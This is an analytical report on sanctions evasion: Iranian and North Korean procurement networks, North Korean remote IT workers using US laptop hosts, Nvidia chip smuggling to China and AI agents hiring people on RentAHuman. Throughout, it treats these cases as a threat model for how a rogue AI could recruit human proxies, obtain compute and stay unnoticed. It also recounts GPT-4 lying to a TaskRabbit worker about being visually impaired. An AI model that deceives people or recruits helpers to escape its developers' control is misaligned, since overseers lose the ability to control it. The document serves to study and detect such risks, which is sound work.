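Bank records can link a person to a company whose own papers don't name them. In May 2023 prosecutors in New York charged Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of a Chinese graphite maker that the United States had sanctioned in 2014 for helping Iran's missile programme. The scheme allegedly ran from March 2019 to September 2022 and aimed to obtain a fine-grained graphite that missile makers use in rocket nozzles. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes two transfers from a New York account to a front company's account in China, one of about $6,255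 in September 2020 and one of $8,840 a year later.

The warning sign in those payments was who was behind the receiving account. Their size would not have led any bank to stop them. American officials regard Karl Lee as the head of the wider network. He has faced charges since 2014, and Cheng complains that China has been slow to prosecute or extradite him and his associates.

Other schemes moved far more money. Between 2009 and 2019, according to the US Treasury, front companies buying tobacco for North Korean firms caused American banks to process at least 310 transactions worth about $74 million. Prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals and a North Korean banker, and Australia extradited one of the Chinese defendants. In October 2025 the Treasury's financial crime analysts reported that suspected Iranian shell companies had already sent about $4.2 billion and received about $4.3 billion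 in the transactions the analysts studied. Hong Kong companies using accounts in China sent most of the outgoing money, and companies in the UAE received most of the incoming money.

One American case shows that a check is of little use when the person under suspicion carries it out. In June 2025 prosecutors unsealed charges against a Russian living in the United States who was the founder, president, treasurer and compliance officer of a cryptocurrency payment company. He allegedly moved about $530 million through American banks and exchanges in under two years, mostly for foreign customers, including one who wanted an export-controlled server. He allegedly told the banks that his company did no business with Russia.

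Banks seem to notice more when someone tells them what to look for. In a French case that FATF describes, the country's financial intelligence unit issued a "call for vigilance" about a person and his companies. Banks then sent in reports, which exposed two French firms that were reselling American electronics to a sanctioned Russian company. In Canada, the police told the financial intelligence unit about an electronics exporter in 2017. They then identified new suspects from the unit's material, which included bank reports, and opened another investigation as a result.

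In 2022 American officials issued an alert asking banks to put a code word on reports about exports to Russia and Belarus, and in 2023 a second alert introduced another for evasion of export controls anywhere in the world. Banks have used the Russian code more, mainly because the restrictions on Russia are broader and violations of them are easier to recognise in a payment than illegal exports in general. Nearly a third of countries did not tell FATF that they used suspicious-transaction reports to detect proliferation finance, and private firms complained that they seldom heard whether their reports had been useful.

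In March 2026, the US Treasury judged that global efforts to set up legal frameworks and controls against proliferation finance were "insufficient", and that the weaknesses it had found in 2024 had persisted. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on North Korean sanctions in March 2024, and a group of governments now does the monitoring outside the UN. The UN's sanctions on Iran, by contrast, came back into force in late September 2025, so banks' duties under the FATF standard once again cover Iran as well as North Korea.

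The Treasury also reports evidence that pressure on individuals can partly work. In 2016 North Korean bankers were living in 14 countries. By late 2025 they were known to be in only two, China and Russia, because host governments had enforced sanctions and North Korea had withdrawn staff. Their departure from the other countries left fewer places to watch, but between 2023 and mid-2024 the bankers in China and Russia still handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

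### New companies, old contacts

In the Pakistani network, a replacement company took one or two months to register, while the Commerce Department took about 17 months to list Odyssey after its first recorded shipment. A government that restricts one company at a time will fall behind. The listings had some effect, since trade through the named companies dwindled and eventually stopped. They also forced the network to set up new firms, which were suspicious because each was recently registered and had a single customer.

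The network could change companies quickly because the same few men stayed in it. They knew the suppliers and the Pakistani customers and trusted one another, and replacing them would have been slow. The Wisconsin Project therefore recommends that the government identify the individuals behind a company instead of listing only the company, which seems right. The lesson would apply less well to an AI agent that hired a different stranger for every job, because an analyst would find fewer repeated contacts. The agent would still need a source of money and a place to have the goods delivered.

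A programme can also be detected through the goods it buys, because it keeps needing the same kinds. One case study listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade* concerns a company that detected large Iranian valve orders by looking at the items and the end users instead of relying on lists. In 2020 Indian customs officers seized autoclaves, pressure vessels with uses in missile production, from a ship bound for Pakistan. India told FATF that the ship's papers misdescribed them, but that the bill of lading linked the importer to Pakistan's missile developer. India is not a neutral source on Pakistani missiles, but other countries' control lists also cover such equipment.

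Officials could check some of these traces earlier with little effort. American exporters have to declare the end user electronically, and Cheng notes that many enter a shipping or trading company, which obviously won't use the goods. Cheng suggests that the government screen the declarations as they arrive, perhaps with AI, and reject those that are plainly wrong. A determined smuggler would enter a more plausible name, but that would be a specific false statement that officials could check.

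Exposed helpers went to prison mainly when they were somewhere the police could reach. Shenghua Wen, a Chinese national in the United States, shipped at least three containers of firearms from California in 2023 on the orders of North Korean officials, who had sent about $2 million. Wen is serving eight years, and the US Treasury mentions no arrest of the officials. A Spaniard who tried to send 200 military-grade radios to Russia also pleaded guilty in an American court, after customs officers detained the shipment. Liu and the co-defendants, by contrast, were in China when they made their purchases.

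## 2018 to 2026: North Korean remote workers and the residents who front for them

North Korea's remote programmers hold jobs at Western companies under other people's names, and most of their pay goes to their government. They have shown that a principal can recruit at least some of its helpers through messages alone, whereas Tahir sat in on the talks with Libya and Iraq's engineers went to Germany to question suppliers in person. The scheme mainly earns money rather than buying goods, but American officials say the money helps fund nuclear weapons and missiles.

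### How a North Korean holds an American job

The worker applies for a remote job under a real American's name, which is often stolen. The company hires the applicant and sends a laptop to an American address. A resident there connects it to the internet and the worker logs in from abroad, so the laptop seems to be where the company expects it. The resident or another helper receives the wages in an account they control and passes the money on. Investigators call a home that hosts such computers a "laptop farm".

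The worker can supply the programming skill but not the legal identity, address or bank account. An honest application would usually fail, because UN sanctions require member countries to send home almost all North Koreans who earn money on their territory.

American prosecutors put the number of workers in the thousands. Most of those sent abroad went to China, and others to Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). That article summarises findings by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the group of governments that now does the work of the UN's former expert panel. A worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The North Korean government takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue,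 according to a public warning the FBI issued in October, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

UN estimates of the scheme's total earnings run as high as $600 million a year. That would take 5,000 people earning $10,000 a month, or about 14,000 earning $3,500, so the top estimate implies a very large workforce or consistently high pay. Eleven governments issued a joint alert about the scheme in July 2026. According to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), a North Korean spokesperson replied that it was "illogical" for the country with the biggest cyber force to complain of cyber threats from others.

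### Christina Chapman's house

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park in Arizona, ran one of the largest such operations that prosecutors have charged. For about three years she received computers from employers, installed software that let the workers log in, and kept the machines running in her home. She helped the workers verify stolen identities, forged payroll cheques and took in wages through her own bank accounts. She also forwarded 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. At one point she had so much work that she hired two assistants, as Gerut reported in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (2025).

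The workers used the identities of 68 Americans and got jobs at 309 American companies, including an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a television network, according to the IRS announcement *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). They also tried to get jobs at two government agencies and mostly failed, perhaps because those agencies check identity more thoroughly.

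Chapman charged $176,850 for her services, or roughly $59,000 a year. That was about 1 per cent of what the scheme earned. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

She told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved, but she knew the work was illegal. She wrote in a private email at the time that she was worried about going to prison, according to the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *From homeless to helping North Korea's weapons program*. She was therefore a witting proxy, though she may not have known who she was working for. When she learned that agents were searching her house, she deleted about ten Skype conversations with the workers.

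### The prosecutions of 2026

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang supervised at least five other residents, who together hosted hundreds of company computers. Both men set up shell companies that made the North Korean workers look like employees of real American firms. Millions of dollars in wages passed through the shell companies' accounts.

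Recruitment in this case was partly in person. Kejia Wang, who managed one of the largest known networks, travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme, and the people he met included a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He therefore had an old personal tie to the network, as many of Khan's associates did.

In early 2024, one of the overseas workers also copied technical files, some marked as subject to export controls, from a Californian defence contractor. The worker had gained access through an ordinary job and took the files over the internet.

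Matthew Knoot of Nashville and Erick Prince of New York ran smaller operations, and each received an 18-month sentence in May. Knoot accepted laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", whose identity the worker was using. Prince's company supplied employers with supposedly certified workers who he knew were abroad and using false names. The two men were the seventh and eighth laptop hosts sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

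In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two of whom it had arrested. The two Americans among them, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo, allegedly worked with people in China to hold jobs at more than 70 companies. Prosecutors say Bostelle lent his name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a worker get hired (Otto, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, 2026). They also say an uncharged Ohio man kept about two dozen laptops online. He allegedly recruited Bostelle too, so in this case the North Koreans had a local recruiter (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026).

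| Residents | Period | US employers | Workers' earnings | Paid to residents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | About three years, to October 2023 | 309 | More than $17 million | $176,850 | 8½ years |
| Wang and Wang, with four others | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | More than 64, with accomplices | More than $943,000, with accomplices | $89,000 | 18 months |
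| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Bostelle and Pena Carrillo | 2019 to 2025 (alleged) | More than 70 | About $3 million | Not stated | Charged October 2026 |

The earnings in the table add up to about $26 million over several years, which is less than 5 per cent of the UN's top estimate for a single year. Most of the trade has therefore not reached an American court, and the cases that did may be unusual.

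### What the residents heard and what they earned

The residents' share ranged from about 1 per cent of the workers' earnings in Chapman's case to about 14 per cent in the Wangs'. Knoot's fees came to less than $1,200 a month. This is low pay for work that carries a prison sentence, which suggests that some residents did not see the risk or badly needed the money.

The FBI describes advertisements on well-known job boards for small freelance tasks, such as attending an interview for someone else or keeping a few laptops at home. The advertiser may claim to be someone from East Asia who needs a temporary American presence, or an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some workers have sought out Americans in financial trouble who would carry out requests without asking questions. The FBI does not say how many people answer such advertisements or how many refuse, so the recruitment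 success rate is unknown.

Some helpers knew more than Chapman says she did. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold and rented out accounts in other people's names on freelance job sites, and managed as many as 871 identities. He wrote in messages that he believed his customers were North Korean, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). Polish police arrested him in May 2024, and an American judge later sentenced him to five years.

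As employers have grown more careful, the residents' tasks have become more physical. Residents now take drug tests, give fingerprints and appear on camera for the workers. Some workers pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the programming. In those jobs, the North Korean mainly manages the work, and the employer never sees them.

A principal abroad can also have someone threatened. According to the FBI, workers have used threats of violence to make Americans keep helping them, and have sent paid helpers to intimidate laptop hosts at home and companies at their offices. A threat may make an unwitting helper afraid to stop, but it also gives that person a strong reason to call the police.

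### How investigators found them

Official announcements describe the searches of these homes in detail but rarely what led agents to them. In Chapman's case, the IRS credits its own criminal investigators and the FBI but doesn't name the first clue. The FBI searched her house in October 2023, seven months before her arrest, and found more than 90 laptops. She had labelled each with the associated employer and identity, which helped her keep track of the jobs and later gave prosecutors a record of them. Prosecutors put the workers' revenue at $6.8 million or more when they charged her in May 2024, and at more than $17 million by her sentencing.

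One network could also lead investigators to another. Didenko's customers included people who were working with Chapman, and one of them asked for a laptop to be sent from one of Didenko's American hosts to Chapman's house. With Didenko's messages, investigators could connect the two operations even if he and Chapman had never spoken.

The wages left bank and tax records. Employers paid them into American accounts, which the authorities could identify and seize, and reported them to the tax agency under the names of people who had never held the jobs. In Chapman's case, these reports created false tax debts for more than 35 Americans, and another victim could not get unemployment benefits. Such victims had good reason to complain, but none of the published accounts describes a case that began with such a complaint.

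CrowdStrike, an American security firm, helped the FBI with the Texas searches in September 2026. Agents went to more than 40 homes and seized about 187 devices, fewer than five per home. The FBI says the workers now prefer more homes with fewer laptops in each, so that a single search ends fewer jobs. This slows the police, but it also requires the workers to recruit many more residents, any of whom might talk. Otto reported that CrowdStrike expected the searches to have a limited, mostly local effect.

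Employers and job platforms can look for mismatches. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which ten other governments joined, lists several, including an account holder whose name differs from the one on the payment account, and one identity document used for several accounts. The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable, because each also turns up in honest remote work, and that aggressive filters would shut out qualified applicants. It recommends that employers keep checking identity after hiring, and that personnel, security and technology staff compare what they have noticed. A recruiter might dismiss an odd video call, and a technician might dismiss odd software, if neither knew what the other had seen.

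### What AI has changed

The workers use AI mostly for tasks that involve words and images. According to Gerut, some use it to run a dozen or more false personas at once. The governments that issued the July alert say language models can produce convincing profiles and messages in a second language, which makes clumsy translation a less useful warning sign. They also tell employers to watch for video that seems manipulated or artificially generated.

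AI has not replaced the residents. The FBI reports that the workers are hiring more of them for a wider range of tasks, mainly to get around better detection and police action. Employers have made the scheme more dependent on people by adding checks that someone must complete in person, such as drug tests, though the workers can pay people to pass some of them.

### The person with the legal identity

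When an employer wants someone in the United States, North Korean workers seem to find it hard to do without a U.S. resident. For freelance jobs that involve no company laptop, a worker may need only a borrowed identity document and account, which someone in a third country can lend. An FBI official therefore slightly overstated the need for American help when a judge sentenced Chapman, saying that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens" like her.

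That resident is also the person police can reach most easily, because the parcels come to a real address and the bank has at least one real name. Of the ten people indicted in the Wangs' case in June 2025 or earlier, the two Wangs are in prison and the other eight were still at large in April 2026. The US government could do no more than sanction two Russians it accused of laundering about $3.5 million each for the workers' employers, according to Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*.

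The residents were easy to find, but Chapman and the Wangs each operated for about three years, and Prince for four, before agents reached them. By then, most of the money had gone abroad. Finding the resident stops the jobs at that address, but it may not identify the principal, particularly if the resident knows the principal only by a name on Skype.

The services North Korea bought this way were simple. Chapman plugged in computers and followed instructions, while the workers did the difficult part, the programming, themselves. An AI agent that is good at software could divide the work the same way, and the North Korean cases suggest it could find people willing to do the simple part. Those cases provide much less evidence that a principal could recruit a skilled machinist or chemist by message, or supervise one well enough to get a working product.

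## 2022 to 2026: AI chips as smuggled goods

An AI agent that wanted to run more copies of itself would need computing hardware before it needed a machinist or a chemist. The most useful kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. The United States restricts their sale to China, but brokers and front companies have been smuggling them there. An illegal trade therefore already exists in the goods such an AI would probably want most.

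### The American controls

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and servers containing them, to China, including Hong Kong. The rules cover any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that have high performance for their size. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and its later H100 about 15,800. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed for China after the first rule. BIS loosened its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for the H200, a successor to the H100, case by case and with a cap on volume. Prosecutors meanwhile kept charging people who had sent the same chips without permission, as CyberScoop pointed out when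 President Trump announced the change. Exporters still needed a licence in December 2026.

### Four prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four cases that prosecutors brought against eleven people between November 2025 and October 2026, over about $974 million in chips and servers. The dollar total is rough because it adds the payments in one case to the value of the goods in the others.

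| Defendants | Goods | Amount | Intermediaries | Declared buyer or destination | Actual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers stopped | $3.89 million received from China | Florida front company, Alabama supplier | False destination | Malaysia and Thailand to China |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Straw buyers, warehouses, Hong Kong logistics company | Customers in the US or in countries that need no licence | China and Hong Kong, partly through Singapore and Malaysia |
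| Liaw, Chang and Sun | Servers with Nvidia chips | At least $510 million | Company in Southeast Asia | The Southeast Asian company | Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China |
| Lui | Servers with GPUs | More than $300 million | Lui's Californian computer company | False paperwork | Malaysia and Singapore to China |

Hsu and Sun have pleaded guilty. The accusations against the others were unproven when prosecutors announced them.

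Some of the fronts were poorly disguised. The Florida front, Janford Realtor, never took part in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). An estate agent buying AI chips resembles one of the red flags on BIS's list, a bakery ordering lasers. But the supplier was allegedly part of the conspiracy, so it had no wish to question the order.

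The source of a payment could also conflict with the shipping documents. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company received more than $50 million from China while falsifying the recipients on shipping documents. A bank could see that the money came from China, but it would have needed the shipping documents to notice the mismatch.

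Greg Lui's case is the newest of the four. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official alleging that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the exports to 2023 and 2024, so at least two years passed between the first export and the arrest.

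### A warehouse in New Jersey

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in the case against Benlin Yuan, gives the clearest account of how investigators caught a shipment. Agents were already investigating the network when, in May 2025, they interviewed a representative of an American warehouse firm. The firm was holding 14 pallets for a logistics company in China and expected 26 more. The customer's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but left out the description of contents that such paperwork normally includes. The representative had also watched visiting "engineers" open boxes marked Nvidia, and had photographs.

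Two days later a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent went to the warehouse and saw two of these engineers covering Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that apparently does not exist. One of them said it was for "export purposes" and that they probably shouldn't discuss it further. Agents then searched the government's export declarations and found that a New York shipping company had been sending "adapters" to Canada since March for a Colorado firm. Its address was a shared office where nobody had heard of the firm.

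The agents took away goods worth about $30.3 million. The people directing the shipment from abroad thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return. They insisted on an inspection of the boxes first, and Yuan allegedly supplied six people to do it, at least four of them employees of his company. The people abroad then paid the money into an account that the US government had set up.

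Like those buyers, an AI principal would depend on messages from people at the scene and might be unable to tell a thief from a federal agent. It would also need someone to open the boxes. Every extra helper is another possible witness, and one of Yuan's employees agreed to give investigators information.

### The dummy servers

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company that is not a defendant. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

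Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. The compliance staff were right to be suspicious, as Khan's colleagues at Almelo were, but here the insiders included a company board member.

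The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working copies in warehouses for inspectors to see, including at an audit in August 2025. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and another man allegedly prepared some of the same copies for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The Justice Department has not announced what first made it suspicious. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

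### Nvidia's position

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

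Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating the company but had found no proof that it smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Five days later, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case and alleged that the conspirators had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

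Nvidia could have followed the rules and still lost track of its chips, because the smuggling may happen two or three sales after its own. But a seller is not allowed to ignore red flags, so it matters what Nvidia had heard about its customers and when. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would help to establish this.

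### How many chips got through

Published estimates of chip smuggling differ partly because they cover different periods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It drew partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which turned up 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several may advertise the same ones.

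Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period up to the end of 2025 and puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. H100-equivalents measure each chip's peak speed relative to that of an H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one, and these figures can't be compared directly with a count of chips.

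Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of Epoch AI's total. The true total could be lower than that, since some allegations may be wrong and some missing chips may have gone elsewhere. But Epoch AI thinks it is probably higher, because much smuggling goes undetected.

Customs records provide a partly independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain such a gap, because smugglers have to mislead American and perhaps Malaysian officials but have much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. However, countries also differ in how they value goods and record those in transit.

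The trade seems to have grown quickly. Allen, who testified to Congress in 2025, knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. By 2025, $1 billion worth of chips had reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

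If an H100 costs about $30,000, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth roughly $20 billion, and the four prosecutions would cover about 5 per cent of that. The real share could be larger, because the Supermicro figure covers only a few weeks of sales. Even so, most of the smuggling has probably not led to charges.

### Checking buyers and locating chips

A seller can ask whether the buyer has anywhere to run the machines. In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to treat it as a red flag if a data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. The guidance is not a separate law, but a seller who ignores it will find it harder to plead ignorance. In 2024 BIS also opened a scheme that lets foreign data centres apply for approval in advance. Those that pass a review of their security and customers can receive chips without a new licence for each shipment. Such checks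 delay honest buyers and add to their expenses.

The Supermicro case suggests that leases and a walk round a warehouse are not enough to confirm that a buyer still has its servers. Better evidence would come from someone the buyer doesn't control, such as the electricity company, because dummy servers draw no power. A buyer might say the real servers are still in storage, but chips lose value quickly, and few honest companies would leave billions of dollars' worth in boxes.

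Inspections of a data center also miss customers who rent its computing power remotely. At Huang's hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs know-your-customer checks, or something similar, to enforce its existing rules.

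Another proposal is to have the chip help confirm its location. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip that answered a server in Singapore that fast could not be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. Ordinary network traffic also causes delays, so a slow reply proves little and someone would still have to investigate.

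The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips and require sellers to report signs that a chip had been diverted. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 that the government explore location verification. Nvidia has developed location software that its customers can choose to install. Congress was still considering further chip controls when Huang testified.

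Nvidia objects to compulsory "kill switches" in its chips because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against chips that can be disabled remotely, but a weaker one against chips that only reply to a message. The commercial objection, that buyers may distrust such chips, is more serious. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Customers elsewhere may also dislike hardware that reports to an American company. A rule for new exports would do little about the chips already in China.

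A chip's location would also reveal less about an unauthorised AI than about a smuggler. American export controls depend on where a chip goes and who receives it, so a chip in the wrong country is good evidence of a violation. But an unauthorised AI could be running on a chip that is still at the chip's declared address. If the AI's human proxies bought the chip from an American dealer and kept it in the United States, the sale would need no export licence, just as Aum Shinrikyo's purchases in Japan needed none.

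### Power, cooling and staff

Chips are much easier to move than to use in large numbers. The New Jersey load filled about 40 pallets, and three lorries came to collect it. It included 91 H200 boards, each with eight chips that use up to 700 watts. At full power, those chips alone would draw about half a megawatt before any cooling, as much as roughly 400 American homes. Whoever ran them would need a substantial electricity supply, a suitable building and technicians to replace failed parts. The landlord, the utility and the technicians would know that the site existed, even if they didn't know what software it ran.

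Sites hundreds of times larger appear in satellite images, planning files and grid records, and researchers already use these sources to estimate a data centre's computing capacity. But data centres are ordinary businesses, so people who see one may have no reason to suspect it. If the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate were all H100s, they would need about 460 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Analysts still disagree by more than a factor of five about how many chips have been smuggled, partly because the chips can be spread across many data centres that also hold legal chips.

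China's government also has little reason to help Americans find those chips. An AI acting against its developer would probably have no government protecting it, so the police could ask the utility and the landlord who was paying for the site. They would have fewer clues if the AI had only a few servers, which can run in an ordinary server room. The need for power and premises therefore limits how far such an AI could expand unnoticed much more than it limits the first few copies.

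## 2023 to 2026: AI agents begin to hire and pay people

Until 2026, the best-known evidence that an AI system could get a stranger to help it came from a single test, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, ran for OpenAI in early 2023 on an early version of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

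A person did much of the work on the model's side too. ARC had no good tool for letting the model use web pages, so a researcher opened pages, clicked and typed as the model directed. The model wrote the messages, including the lie, which it had planned in its written reasoning. ARC also found that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help. The test showed that a model could talk someone into a small favour, but not that it could run the whole transaction.

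By 2026 agents could use websites, email and telephones themselves. The evidence about whom they hired comes mainly from one online marketplace and two small businesses in San Francisco and Stockholm.

### RentAHuman's first two weeks

RentAHuman, the site where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through channels built for software, and the other 204 through the ordinary website. The median price was $25 per worker.

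A person may still have come up with a listing that arrives through a software channel, since they can write a short program to post it or tell an agent exactly what to ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar found several further signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some accounts reused nearly identical wording, and a few listings told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which a person is unlikely to write on purpose. These signs are good evidence that software posted the listings, but they don't establish who chose the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that a human operator may have been behind even the accounts that looked most like agents.

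One such account offered $90 for a designer to draw up a robot shell with exact dimensions and holes for a camera. The listing read "I need a body" and received 31 applications. It is the closest case in the study to an AI system seeking physical capability through a human proxy, although the poster may have meant it as a joke. Another account posted a request for someone to meet a person at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

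Few of the jobs seem to have gone ahead. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, as a single listing can seek hundreds of workers. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places in one passage, or 2.4 per cent, but give a rate of 0.8 per cent in a table. Neither figure reliably measures how much work people did, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Some requesters may therefore be getting work without recording a hire.

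Workers, however, were plentiful. The study reports about 51,000 applications in one passage and about 30,000 in another, which works out to between two and five for every opening. A requester with money would have had little trouble finding someone willing to do a simple job.

### Suspicious listings and simple filters

Mehta and Deshkumar each went through all the listings and sorted the suspicious ones into six categories:

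- reconnaissance and verification (12 listings)
- account fraud (8)
- manipulation of social media (5)
- referral fraud (5)
- impersonation of someone else at work (4)
- getting round a login check (1)

That makes 35, or about one listing in nine. The largest category is the most debatable, because seven of its twelve listings asked people to call a public library and confirm its opening hours. An automated system was collecting the answers, and similar calls could in principle support something harmful, but a developer testing a product might post the same listings.

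Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on wording and numerical thresholds, and applied them to the same listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of them correctly by the researchers' count. They also say that the rules caught every suspicious listing and that each of these went into a category. If the categories contain only 35 listings, no more than 35 flags can be correct, and at least 17 of the 52, about a third, were false alarms.

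Even with that correction, the rules look worthwhile, since they would have cut the number of listings a moderator had to read over two weeks from 303 to 52. But they would be a poor basis for removing listings automatically, and nobody knows how they would perform on new ones, because the researchers wrote them after labelling this set. The rules are also aimed at online fraud. None of them covers buying or delivering equipment, so the result is weak evidence about whether a marketplace would notice an agent trying to acquire it.

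### Who was doing the hiring

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 779 advertised an actual task. The sites' labels attributed 676 of these to a human, 72 to an agent or bot, and 31 to "other". The labels come from users or the platform and outsiders cannot verify them, so it is hard to tell agents from people on RentAHuman.

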